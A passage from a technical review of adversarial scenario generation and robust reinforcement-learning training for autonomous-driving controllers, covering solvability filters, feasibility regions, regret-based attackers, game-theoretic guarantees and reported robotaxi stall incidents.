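The attacker should therefore look for crashes in solvable scenarios, meaning those that at least one controller could get through without a collision. Finding out which scenarios are solvable is difficult.

### How much room a car needs

Suppose the tested car is doing 25 m/s (90 km/h) when another car moves into its lane at 15 m/s and keeps to that speed. The closing speed, Δv, is 10 m/s. If the tested car starts to brake after a delay t and then slows at a rate a, it avoids a collision only if the gap is larger than

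Δv × t + Δv² / (2a)

With a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking at 6 m/s², this is 10 × 0.5 + 100/12 = 13.3 metres. With no delay it is 8.3 metres.

| Gap at the cut-in | Car brakes after 0.5 s | Car brakes at once | Car does not brake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | No collision | No collision | Impact at 10 m/s |
| 10 m | Impact at 6.3 m/s | No collision | Impact at 10 m/s |
| 6 m | Impact at 9.4 m/s | Impact at 5.3 m/s | Impact at 10 m/s |

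A crash after the 20-metre cut-in is the controller's fault. Braking cannot prevent a crash after the 6-metre cut-in. The car can avoid a crash after the 10-metre cut-in only if it reacts almost instantly, so the tester has to decide how fast a reaction to expect.

Whether the tested car can avoid a collision depends on what the attacker does after cutting in, as well as on the gap. If the other car brakes at 6 m/s² as soon as it has moved in, the tested car needs a gap of 45.8 metres instead of 13.3, so a collision after the 20-metre cut-in also becomes unavoidable.

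The controller can still learn from an unavoidable crash if the collision penalty grows with the impact speed. After the 6-metre cut-in, braking immediately nearly halves that speed, but a fixed penalty would be the same whether or not the controller braked.

The car may also be able to swerve. *Teach-to-Crash* (2026) counts a collision as avoidable if, at any instant, the car had at least 5 metres of free space to the side or more than v²/(2 × 6.5) + 1.5 metres of clear road ahead. At 25 m/s, the second condition requires 49.6 metres. That is too strict for the 20-metre cut-in, where the car only has to slow to 15 m/s, not stop. The rule can also be too lenient, since it might be met before the other car has begun to move over. *Teach-to-Crash* treats the resulting rate of avoidable collisions only as weak evidence that a crash exposes a fault.

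### Asking an expert driver

Mei and colleagues' method, AlignADV, makes solvability a condition on the attacker. In their formulation, the attacker chooses a scenario x to

minimise J(π, x), subject to max J(π′, x) ≥ δ

J(π, x) is the return of the current controller in that scenario. The maximum is over all possible controllers π′, and δ is the lowest return that counts as safe.

Nobody can test every possible controller, so AlignADV tests only one, a rule-based expert. For each nine-second recorded traffic scene, a motion-prediction model generates 32 paths for a vehicle near the tested car. The simulator runs each path with the expert driving the tested car. Mei and colleagues label the path solvable if the expert avoids a collision and completes at least 85 per cent of its route.

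The expert has the exact near-future positions of every other vehicle. It predicts its own movement and checks whether its outline will overlap another vehicle's. If it predicts a collision from the front or side, it brakes to a stop. If a vehicle is about to hit it from behind and the road ahead is clear, it accelerates. It steers only to follow its lane.

These labels then serve to retrain the motion-prediction model by direct preference optimisation, a method that learns from pairs of better and worse examples. Each pair consists of a solvable path w and an unsolvable path l from the same scene. If G is the probability that the retrained model gives a path and G₀ the probability that the original model gave it, the loss for the pair is

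−log σ( β [ log(G(w)/G₀(w)) − log(G(l)/G₀(l)) ] )

σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is 0.05. Before retraining, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If the model makes w twice as likely and l half as likely, the loss falls to 0.66. A small β like this one lets the model move a long way from the original before the loss flattens out.

Mei and colleagues leave out scenes in which all 32 paths are solvable. If no path in a scene is solvable, they prefer the one on which the expert gets further before it crashes.

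The number of unsolvable paths fell from 606 to 20, which raised the solvable share from 96.05 to 99.87 per cent. The model apparently did not achieve this by proposing harmless paths, though it could have, because the loss contains no reward for danger. The average minimum time to collision barely changed, from 0.582 to 0.577 seconds, and the paths remained about as varied as before.

However, the same expert supplied the labels and judged the result. The percentages also match a total of 32 paths for each of the experiment's 480 scenes, so the count probably includes scenes on which Mei and colleagues retrained the model.

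Although 96 per cent of the original model's paths were solvable, the share of unsolvable attacks in training could have been much higher than 4 per cent. The attacker picks the path with the highest estimated chance of a collision, rather than a random one, and the 606 unsolvable paths amount to more than one per scene.

This selection also determines whether AlignADV is a zero-sum or general-sum game. The formula above describes a constrained zero-sum game, but an attacker that picks paths by their chance of a collision has a general-sum objective.

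### Choosing what to practise

Solvable scenarios can still waste training time if the controller already handles them. AlignADV therefore predicts the controller's chance of success, p, in each scenario and weights its selection by 1 − p. A scenario with a predicted success rate of 20 per cent is eight times as likely to be selected as one at 90 per cent.

The prediction has to take less computation than running the scenario. Mei and colleagues record what the controller does in 149 fixed traffic situations, which they call its behavioural fingerprint. They also give the current controller 20 moments from an earlier drive through the scenario, and use its own critics and those of two trained experts to rate the action it outputs for each. A neural network turns all this into a probability, which they update every 25,000 training steps.

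The network predicted success or failure correctly in 72.9 per cent of cases. In the tenth of cases where it was most confident of failure, it was right 88.5 per cent of the time, compared with 79.6 per cent for the best simple rule. Removing the fingerprint lowered the network's two accuracy figures only slightly, to 72.8 and 87.4 per cent, although Mei and colleagues call it essential. Removing summary statistics of the critics' ratings lowered them further, to 69.8 and 83.6 per cent.

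This way of choosing scenarios depends heavily on the solvability filter. An unsolvable scenario always has a success rate of zero, so it keeps the maximum weight however good the controller becomes. If 4 per cent of scenarios are unsolvable and the controller succeeds in 85 per cent of the others, then even with accurate predictions, about 22 per cent of its training would go to scenarios it can never solve. If 0.13 per cent are unsolvable, that share is under 1 per cent.

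Mei and colleagues trained controllers on 382 scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset and tested them on the other 98. The table compares recorded traffic, attacks by CAT, and solvable attacks with four ways of choosing the scenarios. The spreads are standard deviations across training runs.

| Training scenarios | Choice of scenario | Crashes, normal traffic | Crashes, under attack | Route completed, normal traffic | Steps until crashes in normal traffic fall below 16% |
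|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | Random | 18.7% ± 2.7 | 40.3% ± 1.5 | 73.7% | Not reached |
| CAT | Random | 16.0% ± 1.3 | 35.8% ± 2.0 | 75.7% | 950,002 |
| Solvable | Random | 14.8% ± 2.6 | 33.3% ± 1.3 | 77.8% | 692,842 |
| Solvable | Fixed difficulty score | 14.7% ± 2.3 | 35.5% ± 4.4 | 74.5% | 876,497 |
| Solvable | Past results | 14.9% ± 1.1 | 35.0% ± 1.9 | 77.1% | 913,249 |
| Solvable | Predicted success | 11.8% ± 1.8 | 31.4% ± 3.5 | 79.3% | 564,274 |

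The full method reached the 16 per cent threshold in 40.6 per cent fewer steps than CAT, which is the most favourable comparison. The CAT-trained controller finished at 15.95 per cent and only just crossed the threshold near the end of its million steps, so a slightly different threshold could change the saving a good deal. For the equivalent threshold under attack, the saving was 30.9 per cent. Neither figure includes the simulation needed to label the paths and train the predictor.

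Solvability alone accounts for just over a quarter of the improvement over CAT in normal traffic and more than half of it under attack. Its contribution in normal traffic, 1.2 percentage points, is smaller than the spread between runs. The controllers trained on solvable attacks crashed less and completed more of their routes, so they did not become safer merely by stopping. No run combines CAT's attacks with predicted success, so the experiment does not show how much the filter matters to the choice of scenarios.

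### An expert can be too weak and too well informed

A weak expert fails in hard scenarios that a better driver could solve, and the filter then discards them. AlignADV's expert never swerves, so it may crash where a lane change would have avoided the collision. It must also complete 85 per cent of its route in nine seconds, so AlignADV may label a scenario unsolvable when the only safe response is to stop and wait, even if nobody crashes.

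An expert with privileged information makes the opposite mistake. If the expert starts braking one second before the other car moves over in the 6-metre cut-in, it has slowed to 19 m/s and dropped back 3 metres by the time of the cut-in. The gap is then 9 metres and the closing speed is 4 m/s, so the expert needs only 1.3 metres to avoid the crash. AlignADV would keep this scenario, even though a controller without foreknowledge could brake in time only by driving as if every neighbouring car were about to cut in.

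*Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) limits this foreknowledge. Its method first fixes the attack against a car that does not react. It then works out a response in which the tested car must continue as before until the attack has begun and a reaction delay has passed. In one cut-in, the car can still avoid a collision by braking at 2.8 m/s², which is much gentler than an emergency stop.

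### Keeping the attacker inside a feasible region

AlignADV judges whole paths. Chen, Lei and colleagues (2024), in *FREA*, judge each moment, asking whether the tested car could still escape. They define a danger value h, which is 18 if another vehicle is within ten centimetres of the tested car and −1 otherwise. The value of a state is then

V(s) = min over controllers of (max over future steps of h)

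If V(s) is zero or less, some controller can keep clear of other vehicles from that state onwards. All such states form the largest feasible region.

A neural network estimates V from 300,000 recorded simulation steps. While the tested car stays inside the region, the attacker learns from its own reward. When the car is outside the region or about to leave it, the training update is instead meant to reduce the danger to the car.

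In *FREA*, the attacker earns reward for approaching a point on the tested car's route, with a bonus of 15 for reaching it and a penalty of 15 for hitting any third vehicle. It earns nothing for hitting the tested car. The game is therefore general-sum, but the attacker seeks conflicts rather than collisions.

Chen and colleagues tested it in the CARLA simulator on two town maps. For drives that ended in a crash, the table lists the distance at the moment the tested car first left the estimated region.

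| Attacker | Collisions, Town05 | Collisions, Town02 | Distance, Town05 | Distance, Town02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feasibility limit | 37.5% | 30.0% | 10.6 m | 12.4 m |
| Penalty for leaving the region | 11.3% | 24.3% | 9.1 m | 9.2 m |
| *FREA* | 5.0% | 5.7% | 6.3 m | 4.9 m |

A shorter distance means escape remained possible for longer. The penalty worked less well than *FREA*'s rule, perhaps because it was at most 1 point per step, while the bonus for reaching the conflict point was 15. This measure somewhat favours *FREA* because it relies on the same estimated region that guided *FREA*'s attacker.

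Chen and colleagues also trained controllers against these attackers. In ordinary Town05 traffic, a controller trained without an attacker crashed in 11 per cent of runs, one trained against the unlimited attacker in 17 per cent, and one trained against *FREA* in 3 per cent. In ordinary Town02 traffic, the rates were almost equal, at 39, 40 and 40 per cent. When *FREA* was the attacker, the controller trained against it crashed least on both maps, but in 31 and 73 per cent of runs. The Town05 figures fit the view that unavoidable attacks harm training, but removing them did not reduce crashes in ordinary Town02 traffic.

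If the recordings contain few skilful escapes, the network may leave a solvable state out of the estimated region and steer the attacker away from a fair test. It may also include a state where a collision is unavoidable if the recordings contain few dangerous states. Chen and colleagues report that the estimate was unstable under different settings, which they blame mainly on too little data.

### Rewarding the attacker for regret

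A third approach lets a second controller attempt the same scenario. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) call their version PAIRED. The attacker's reward is the regret, which is the second controller's return minus that of the controller in training. The returns below are invented to show the effect.

| Scenario | Controller's return | Second controller's return | Zero-sum attacker's reward | Regret attacker's reward |
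|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both get through | 10 | 10 | −10 | 0 |
| Only the second gets through | −5 | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Both crash | −5 | −5 | 5 | 0 |
| Both get through, the first slowly | 6 | 10 | −6 | 4 |

The zero-sum attacker gets the same reward for an avoidable crash as for an unavoidable one, while the regret attacker gets no reward when both controllers crash. The regret attacker also tends to start with easy problems, because the second controller usually gets more reward on those.

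PAIRED is a zero-sum game in regret, with the attacker and the second controller on one side and the controller in training on the other. But the attacker's reward is not the negative of the controller's return, so its objective is general-sum under the definition used for driving attackers. The last row shows that the attacker can still earn reward by slowing the car. A tester who wants only crashes could give the attacker a reward of 1 when the controller in training crashes and the second controller does not, and 0 otherwise.

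Dennis and colleagues prove that minimising the largest regret leads to a policy that succeeds wherever success is possible, if such a policy exists and the returns for successes and for failures each vary by less than the gap between the two groups. The left-turn reward of Fan and colleagues does not meet the condition on returns. In the earlier calculation, an undisturbed crossing returned 17.3, a crash 12.0 and an early stop 1.7, so the two failures differ by 10.3, but the crossing returns only 5.3 more than the crash. A reward of 1 for arriving and 0 for anything else would meet this condition.

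The experiments used mazes and a simulated hopping robot, not driving. In a human-designed labyrinth, controllers trained with PAIRED found the goal in 40 per cent of trials, compared with 10 per cent after zero-sum training and none after training on random mazes. In the robot experiment, once Dennis and colleagues stopped limiting the attackers' strength, the zero-sum attacker drove the controller's reward to zero for the rest of training, while the regret attacker kept the task solvable.

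The second controller is another expert that can err. If it has not yet learned to handle a hard scenario in which the collision is avoidable, both controllers fail and the attacker is not rewarded for proposing that scenario again. The second controller can also seem better through luck, because PAIRED compares its best attempt with the first controller's average. If each succeeds half the time and has four attempts, the second will succeed at least once in 94 per cent of cases, and the regret will average 0.94 − 0.5 = 0.44 even though neither controller is better.

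*Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2024) points out that a controller can have high regret even when it is already doing as well as its limited view of the world allows, so high regret does not always mean that the controller has something to learn. For example, if a pedestrian steps out from behind one parked van in a thousand, a controller that has practised that exact scene will brake in time, but one that cannot tell which van hides the pedestrian would have to brake for every van.

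### What vehicle rules count as preventable

UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2021, covers automated lane-keeping systems. Where it sets no specific requirement, the system must perform at the level at which "a competent and careful human driver could minimize the risks", according to the text reproduced by Lexploria. The regulation's rule on cut-ins applies only if, among other conditions, the vehicle cutting in maintains its speed, so the rule does not cover a car that brakes hard straight after moving over.

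The regulation provides two models of such a driver for three kinds of motorway event. The models separate preventable scenarios, in which the system has to avoid an accident, from unpreventable ones, in which it can only make the accident less severe (Mattas et al., 2022, *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*).

In *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026) test whether a collision was avoidable. They record the collision, keep the attacker's path fixed, and replay the encounter with a model driver controlling the tested car's speed. The collision counts against the original controller only if the model driver avoids it. This is a form of regret that counts only crashes and uses a fixed second driver for comparison. However, their published reward function rewards the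 attacker for closing in and colliding, and has no term for the model driver.

They applied the test to collisions from several attackers on the nuScenes dataset of city driving. They mainly used a model that the regulation prescribes, and checked the results against a Japanese driver model and a set of formal safety distances.

| Attacker | Preventable, main model | Preventable, Japanese model | Preventable, safety distances |
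|---|---|---|---|
| STRIVE | 7.3% | 5.8% | 6.1% |
| SafeSim | 44.8% | 44.8% | 44.8% |
| Rule-based attacker inspired by CAT | 21.1% | 36.4% | 15.0% |
| Xiao and colleagues' attacker | 88.7% | 79.7% | 97.1% |

By this standard, most of the collisions that the three earlier attackers caused provide no information about the controller. This is hard to reconcile with the 96 per cent solvability rate that Mei and colleagues found before any retraining. However, their rate covers all proposed paths, including many that may never have caused a crash, and their expert had access to information about the future. The CAT-inspired attacker was also a simplified version that broke the limits on acceleration or its rate of change in 73 per cent of time steps. Solvability rates from different papers are therefore comparable only if the expert and the set of scenarios are the same.

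The model drivers only brake, so crashes that only steering could have prevented count as unavoidable. Xiao and colleagues think this partly explains why the preventable share of their attacker's crashes dropped to 57.5 per cent at roundabouts.

The models may also be less capable than real people. *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* replayed 38 cut-ins in which human drivers had narrowly avoided a crash. One of the regulation's two models generally braked later than the humans had, and it crashed in three of the cut-ins. A tester who relied on that model would excuse a controller for crashes that ordinary drivers avoided.

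Whether a crash counts as preventable also depends on when the model driver takes over. If the tested car was following too closely, the crash may seem unpreventable in a replay that starts when the car in front brakes, even though the controller caused the danger. A replay from the start of the episode would show that the crash was preventable.

With Xiao and colleagues' attacker, 73.8 per cent of the collisions were preventable under all three standards, 2.2 per cent under none, and the remaining 24 per cent under only one or two. In an approval test, it seems fair to count only the first group against the controller and report the last group separately. The last group is probably worth keeping in training, because a computer can react faster than a careful human and may learn to avoid some crashes that the human could not.

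## What the controller can still be guaranteed

A controller hardened against one attacker may later face a different one. The solution of a zero-sum game gives some protection, because it guarantees the controller a minimum expected return whatever the attacker does. A general-sum game provides no such guarantee. Whether that is a serious loss depends on what the minimum covers and how close training can get to it.

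### A game with a value

Suppose a controller can drive briskly or cautiously, and an attacker can try to stall the car or crash it. The figures are invented for illustration.

| | Stall attack | Crash attack |
|---|---|---|
| Brisk controller | Return 2, no collisions | Return 13 before penalties, collision probability 0.9 |
| Guarded controller | Return 6, no collisions | Return 10 before penalties, collision probability 0.1 |

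With a collision penalty of 1, the crash attack leaves the brisk controller with 13 − 0.9 = 12.1 and the guarded one with 10 − 0.1 = 9.9. A zero-sum attacker therefore does better by stalling the car, whichever way the controller drives. The controller's best reply to a stall attack is guarded driving, which returns 6, so stalling and guarded driving form an equilibrium.

The return of 6 is the value of the game. A guarded controller gets at least 6 against either attack, and an attacker that stalls the car holds either controller to at most 6. In general, if J(π, ν) is the controller's expected return when it uses policy π and the attacker uses policy ν, a value V exists when

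max over π of (min over ν of J(π, ν)) = min over ν of (max over π of J(π, ν)) = V

The controller chooses first on the left side and the attacker chooses first on the right. The left side can never be larger, because the player who chooses second has the advantage of knowing the other's policy.

The two sides of the equality may differ if the players cannot randomise. Suppose the controller must brace for a push from the left or the right, and earns 10 if it guesses correctly and 0 otherwise. If it commits to one side first, the attacker pushes from the other and the return is 0. If the attacker commits first, the return is 10. When both can randomise, each picks left or right with equal probability, and the value is 5. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) gives the equality for the kind of game that Pinto and colleagues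 introduced, assuming finite sets of states and actions. Speed and steering are continuous, so the equality needs further mathematical conditions to hold for driving.

### What the floor covers

A controller that solves the left side is guaranteed a return of at least V against every attacker that stays within the perturbation bound, attack budget and simulator that define the game. This includes attackers that were not used in training. If V was calculated for a perturbation bound of 0.03, an attacker that changes observations by 0.05 can push the return below V.

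The controller's guaranteed minimum return can cover errors in the simulator only if the designer treats those errors as part of the attack. *Toward Online Robust Zero-Sum Markov Games with Function Approximation* (2026) adds a player called "Nature", which chooses how the environment behaves and, like the attacker, tries to minimise the controller's return. The game stops being zero-sum if each player instead assumes the environment that is worst for itself. For example, suppose the controller's return is 4 on a wet road and 10 on a dry one, so the attacker's is −4 or −10. The controller then assumes a return of 4 and the attacker assumes −10, which don't sum to zero.

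The floor also applies to return and not to collisions. In the left turn of Fan and colleagues, a crash at step 15 returned 12.0 in the earlier calculation, so even a floor of 12 would allow the car to crash in every episode. A larger penalty makes the floor more informative about crashes. If an undisturbed crossing returns at most 17.3 and each crash costs C, an expected return of at least V limits the probability of a crash to

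(17.3 − V) / C

An attacker that can always stop the car after two steps keeps V at 1.7 or lower. With V at 1.7, the formula gives no limit for a penalty of 1 and a limit of 7.8 per cent for a penalty of 200. The attacker's ability to stop the car therefore weakens the floor's guarantee about crashes.

### Why training only approximates it

Deep reinforcement learning adjusts the weights of neural networks in small steps, and the return is not a simple function of those weights. Training can therefore end at a policy that no small change improves, even though a very different policy would be better. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training*, add that the two sides of the minimax equation are generally unequal for policies of this kind, so it matters which player moves first even in a zero-sum game.

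*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) points out that neither player faces a fixed environment, because both are learning at once. Fictitious self-play reduces the cycling that can result, but its convergence guarantee assumes that each player finds an accurate best response, which a neural network may not find.

A reported worst-case return usually comes from one trained attacker, and a better attacker might lower it, sometimes by a large amount. Bai and colleagues' attack succeeded far more often than SA-RL on the same robot tasks, so a tester who had only SA-RL would have greatly overestimated the robot's resistance. Such a test gives an upper estimate of the true worst-case return, even when both players trained on a perfectly zero-sum reward.

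A designer who switches from a zero-sum to a general-sum objective gives up a lower bound on the controller's return, but that bound is only approximate, and its accuracy is unknown. The designer therefore loses less than the mathematics of zero-sum games might suggest, although zero-sum training does at least aim to raise the controller's lowest return.

### What a general-sum game lacks

A general-sum game can have several equilibria with different returns for the controller, and this happens easily with a collision-only attacker. Suppose the guarded controller in the small game never crashes, and the collision penalty is 10. The attacker gets no reward from either attack, so it is indifferent between them. Guarded driving is the best reply to both, so both combinations are equilibria, but the controller's return is 6 in one and 10 in the other. As the controller gets better at avoiding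 crashes, the attacker's objective determines less of what else the attacker does to the car.

In a general-sum game, policies from different equilibria may also fail when combined. In any zero-sum game, the return is still V when a controller from one equilibrium meets an attacker from another. This does not hold for the two drivers at the traffic light. In one equilibrium the first driver goes and the second waits, and in another they swap roles. If each driver has learned the equilibrium in which it goes, they both go and lose 10. An attacker with its own journey can get into the same kind of conflict with the controller.

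Reaching an equilibrium is harder too. Garrido-Merchán lists theorems that rule out guaranteed convergence to equilibrium by uncoupled learning, in which each player adjusts its policy without using the other's reward. Alternating training with ordinary algorithms such as PPO is uncoupled. It may still converge in a particular driving task, but nobody can assume in advance that it will.

Most importantly for safety, a controller's return at a general-sum equilibrium is not a lower bound on its return against other attackers. With a penalty of 1, the brisk controller gets 12.1 against a collision-only attacker, but only 2 against a stall attack. Every controller has some lowest return, but general-sum training does not measure it or optimize for it. A tester can estimate it afterwards by freezing the controller and training a zero-sum attacker against it.

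### When the attacker's new objective helps

The small game also shows that a collision-only attacker can leave the controller more likely to crash. This attacker's reward is the collision probability, so it always chooses the crash attack. The controller then picks the driving style with the higher return under that attack.

| Collision penalty | Attacker | Attack | Controller's choice | Return | Collisions |
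|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Zero-sum | Stall | Guarded | 6 | 0% |
| 1 | Collision-only | Crash | Brisk | 12.1 | 90% |
| 10 | Zero-sum | Stall | Guarded | 6 | 0% |
| 10 | Collision-only | Crash | Guarded | 9 | 10% |

With a penalty of 1, training against the collision-only attacker produces a controller that crashes 90 per cent of the time. The controller experiences many crashes in training, but avoiding them is not worth driving more slowly, since guarded driving would return only 9.9. With a penalty of 10, brisk driving returns 13 − 9 = 4 and guarded driving returns 10 − 1 = 9, so training produces a guarded controller. The controller switches at a penalty of 3.75, where the two returns are equal.

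The zero-sum attacker stalls the car at both penalties. It would switch to crashing the guarded controller only if the penalty were above 40. Even so, the controller trained against it at a penalty of 1 would crash in 10 per cent of episodes under a crash attack, far less often than the one trained against crashes. This is partly a result of the game's setup, in which guarded driving happens to help against both attacks. A controller that learned to resist stalls by ignoring suspicious observations might be easier to crash.

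Changing the attacker's objective therefore makes a controller more robust only if the controller's own reward gives it enough incentive to avoid crashes. A designer who adopts a collision-only attacker should also check that reward, especially if its collision penalty is as low as the 1 used in the left-turn simulation. The game does not show what happens in that simulation, where the returns and available policies are different.

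### A limit on collisions

The controller can be given a limit on collisions instead of a larger penalty. Let K(π, ν) be the probability of a collision in an episode. The controller maximises its return J(π, ν) subject to

K(π, ν) ≤ d

where ν is the permitted attacker that causes the most collisions against π. No other permitted attacker can cause more than this one, so every one of them is held to the same limit, d. The full game is still general-sum, but the part of it that concerns collisions is a worst-case problem again.

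In the small game, limiting the collision probability to 0.2 rules out the brisk controller whatever the penalty is. The guarded controller meets the limit because it crashes with a probability of 0.1. The designer only has to decide what collision rate is acceptable under attack, instead of finding a penalty above 3.75. Fan and colleagues also train their controller with constraints.

A controller that stays under this ceiling when tested against a poor attacker may exceed it against a better one. Discounting can also loosen the ceiling, because later collisions count for less. With γ = 0.99, a limit of 0.2 on discounted collisions would allow crashes at step 30 in up to 27 per cent of episodes.

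The limit also leaves the controller open to attackers that aim to stop it. Suppose the small game also includes a skittish controller, which brakes to a halt whenever its observations look odd. It returns 11 before penalties under the crash attack, with a collision probability of 0.05, but only 1 under the stall attack. With a penalty of 1, it gets 10.95 against the collision-only attacker, more than the guarded controller's 9.9, and it easily meets the limit. Training against the collision-only attacker will therefore produce the skittish controller. An attacker that later tries to stall it will succeed, and the limit won't prevent this because no collision takes place.

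### When stopping is dangerous

Whether this matters depends on how harmful a stall is. A car that stops during a simulated left turn loses reward and the episode ends, but on a real road other vehicles have to get past it.

On 31 March 2026, more than 100 driverless taxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped on the roads of Wuhan. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026), some passengers were afraid to get out because their taxi had stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides. Police reported no injuries. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) reports that videos online showed some cars being hit from behind, though this was not a police finding.

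The cause is uncertain. Police called it a system malfunction, and an academic quoted by Wang thought a broken communication link was more likely than a fault in the driving software. ChinaEVHome's *Baidu-Backed Apollo Go Robotaxis Freeze Mid-Road in Wuhan After System Fault* (2026) reports that the authorities thought the cars had probably triggered a "minimal risk" self-check. If so, a response meant to keep the cars safe left them in moving traffic.

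A stopped car can also do harm without being hit. On 1 March 2026, a driverless Waymo taxi stopped across a road in Austin and temporarily blocked emergency crews on their way to a mass shooting, according to Land Line's *Driverless taxi keeps emergency responders from Austin shooting* (2026). Futurism's *Emergency Responders Say They're Now Unpaid "Roadside Assistance" for Confused Waymos* reports that an ambulance had to reverse and find another route. It also reports that police had to help clear stopped Waymo taxis from at least four junctions during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025.

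In July, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA (2026), told developers that it had found a clear pattern of driverless cars interfering with emergency services, including by blocking ambulances. It rejected the idea that emergency scenes were rare "edge cases". After similar incidents, Texas will require licences and emergency response plans, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026).

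These reports show that a stall can be a serious failure. A car that waits at the kerb may cause only a delay, but one that stops in a fast lane or in front of an ambulance can endanger lives. None of the reports describes an attack on a controller, and they don't give the rates needed to compare the harm from stalls with the harm from crashes.

This weakens one common argument for collision-only attackers, that the stalls they ignore are minor. A collision-only attacker may still find stops that lead to a rear-end crash if the simulator lets following traffic hit the stopped car, but it gets no reward for making the car block an ambulance. The designer could train a second attacker to stop the car in a traffic lane and set a separate limit on how often it succeeds. Each kind of failure would then have its own limit, as long as each attacker was close to the strongest permitted one. A single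 combined reward would make it harder to tell which limit the controller had exceeded.

### The controller moves first

Developers choose a controller before they release it, and attackers can study it before they attack. Huang and colleagues therefore model hardening as a Stackelberg game, in which the controller, as leader, commits to a policy and the attacker, as follower, chooses the best reply.

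The order of play can considerably change the result of a general-sum game. Suppose an attacker drives another car and earns 0.2 for completing its journey if it does not attack the controller. If it attacks, its payoff is the probability of a crash, which is 0.9 against a brisk controller and 0.1 against a guarded one.

| | Attacker leaves the car alone | Attacker attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Brisk controller's return | 16 | 4 |
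| Guarded controller's return | 14 | 9 |

If the players adapt to each other in turn, they cycle. The attacker attacks a brisk controller, the controller switches to guarded driving, the attacker stops attacking, and the controller becomes brisk again. If they choose simultaneously, the only equilibrium is random, with the attacker attacking in two episodes out of seven and the controller getting about 12.6 on average. If the controller commits to guarded driving, the attacker does better by completing its own journey than by attacking, and the controller gets 14.

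Huang and colleagues state that, under certain smoothness conditions, leading gives the controller at least as much as its best equilibrium of simultaneous play, provided the attacker always has exactly one best reply. This last condition fails when a collision-only attacker cannot cause a crash, because all its policies then earn it zero. When replies tie, their definition of a solution assumes the attacker chooses the one that is worst for the controller.

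The commitment gives the controller the best return it can get against a single attacker whose objective is known. An attacker with a different objective may respond differently, so the commitment does not restore the minimum return guaranteed in the zero-sum game.

In their method, that objective is a weighted combination:

α × (−J) + (1 − α) × J_best

J is the controller's return, and J_best is the highest return any controller could get in the same environment. Training a second controller, called the oracle, gives an estimate of J_best. At α = 1 the game is zero-sum, and at α = 0.5 the attacker's reward is half the regret used by Dennis and colleagues. The table shows the attacker's reward when the controller's return is −5 for a crash and 10 for a successful drive.

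| α | Both controllers crash | Only the oracle gets through |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 7.5 |
| 0 | −5 | 10 |

When the setting is 0, the attacker looks for an environment where the oracle does well, regardless of how the trained controller performs. No setting makes the attacker seek collisions specifically.

The controller's training also has to take account of the attacker's reply. An ordinary update estimates how the return would change if the attacker stayed the same. Huang and colleagues add a second term:

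dJ/dθ = ∂J/∂θ + (dψ/dθ) × ∂J/∂ψ

Here θ stands for the controller's weights and ψ for the attacker's. The added term estimates how the attacker would respond to a change in the controller and how that response would affect the return. Computing it is very slow for large networks because it requires second derivatives, whose number grows with the square of the number of weights. The convergence guarantee is also local, so training may settle on a solution that is best only among similar policies.

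The test scenario was a motorway merge. The controller had to leave a slip road before it ended, without hitting a car in the middle lane, and the attacker set how aggressively that car accelerated. A zero-sum attacker quickly learned to block the lane before the controller could enter it. After about 20 training iterations, the controller's reward had fallen to its lowest possible level and stayed there. The controller's car drove into the end of the slip road.

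With the Stackelberg method and α = 0.5, the controller learned to enter the middle lane and continue directly to the far lane, away from the other car. Huang and colleagues then tested five trained controllers per method for 48 episodes each, varying the other car's aggressiveness from 0 to 10. The Stackelberg controllers earned a much higher average reward than those trained with the zero-sum method or without an attacker, and their results varied less.

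This supports the concern that a zero-sum attacker can make a task unsolvable. It does not support the claim that such an attacker settles for harmless failures, because the blocked car crashed. The comparison changed both the attacker's objective and the training algorithm, so their effects cannot be separated in the driving results.

Huang and colleagues' second task, landing a simulated spacecraft with delayed controls, better separates the effect of the Stackelberg update from that of α. With α fixed at 0.5, the Stackelberg update made training more stable than two common alternatives did. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial Regularization* (2023) also found that training was more stable when the policy led and the attack followed. When Huang and colleagues varied α in the landing task, 0.4 and 0.5 worked well, while 0.6 and 1 produced overly cautious controllers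 and 0 produced fragile ones. If driving is similar, even a modest zero-sum component may make a controller too cautious, but they did not compare α values on the merging task.

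## Training the controller against a collision-seeking attacker

Hardening a controller requires an attacker that reliably causes crashes and a way for the controller to learn from them without getting worse at driving in normal traffic. Two closely related methods try to do this with a collision-only attacker. IGCARL (Fan and colleagues) lets the attacker interfere at every step and limits how far the controller's behaviour may change in response. CARRL (Wei and colleagues) lets the attacker interfere at most five times per episode and changes how the controller uses its experience.

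Both teams use the unprotected left turn in SUMO described earlier, with the same driving reward of v/15 − c and episodes of at most 30 steps. The attacker again picks an acceleration and perturbs the observations, within the bound ε, to make the controller choose it. By default, a new vehicle arrives with probability 0.5 each second.

### How training under attack goes wrong

An attacker might make an oncoming car that is 30 metres away appear to be 36 metres away, so that the controller pulls out and crashes. After enough of these crashes, the controller learns to wait whenever it observes a 36-metre gap, even in normal traffic, where the gap is real and leaves room to turn. The distances are invented, but Fan and colleagues call this kind of problem policy drift, in which the controller adapts to false observations and then applies what it has learned to true ones.

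Training against an attacker can also make a controller worse at normal driving. The same neural network handles normal and attacked driving, so an update that improves one can harm the other. If nearly all the training experience comes from attacked driving, little of it will correct harm to normal driving. *Zeroth-Order Optimization Attacks on Deep Reinforcement* reports that adversarial training made driving controllers more robust but lowered their overall performance.

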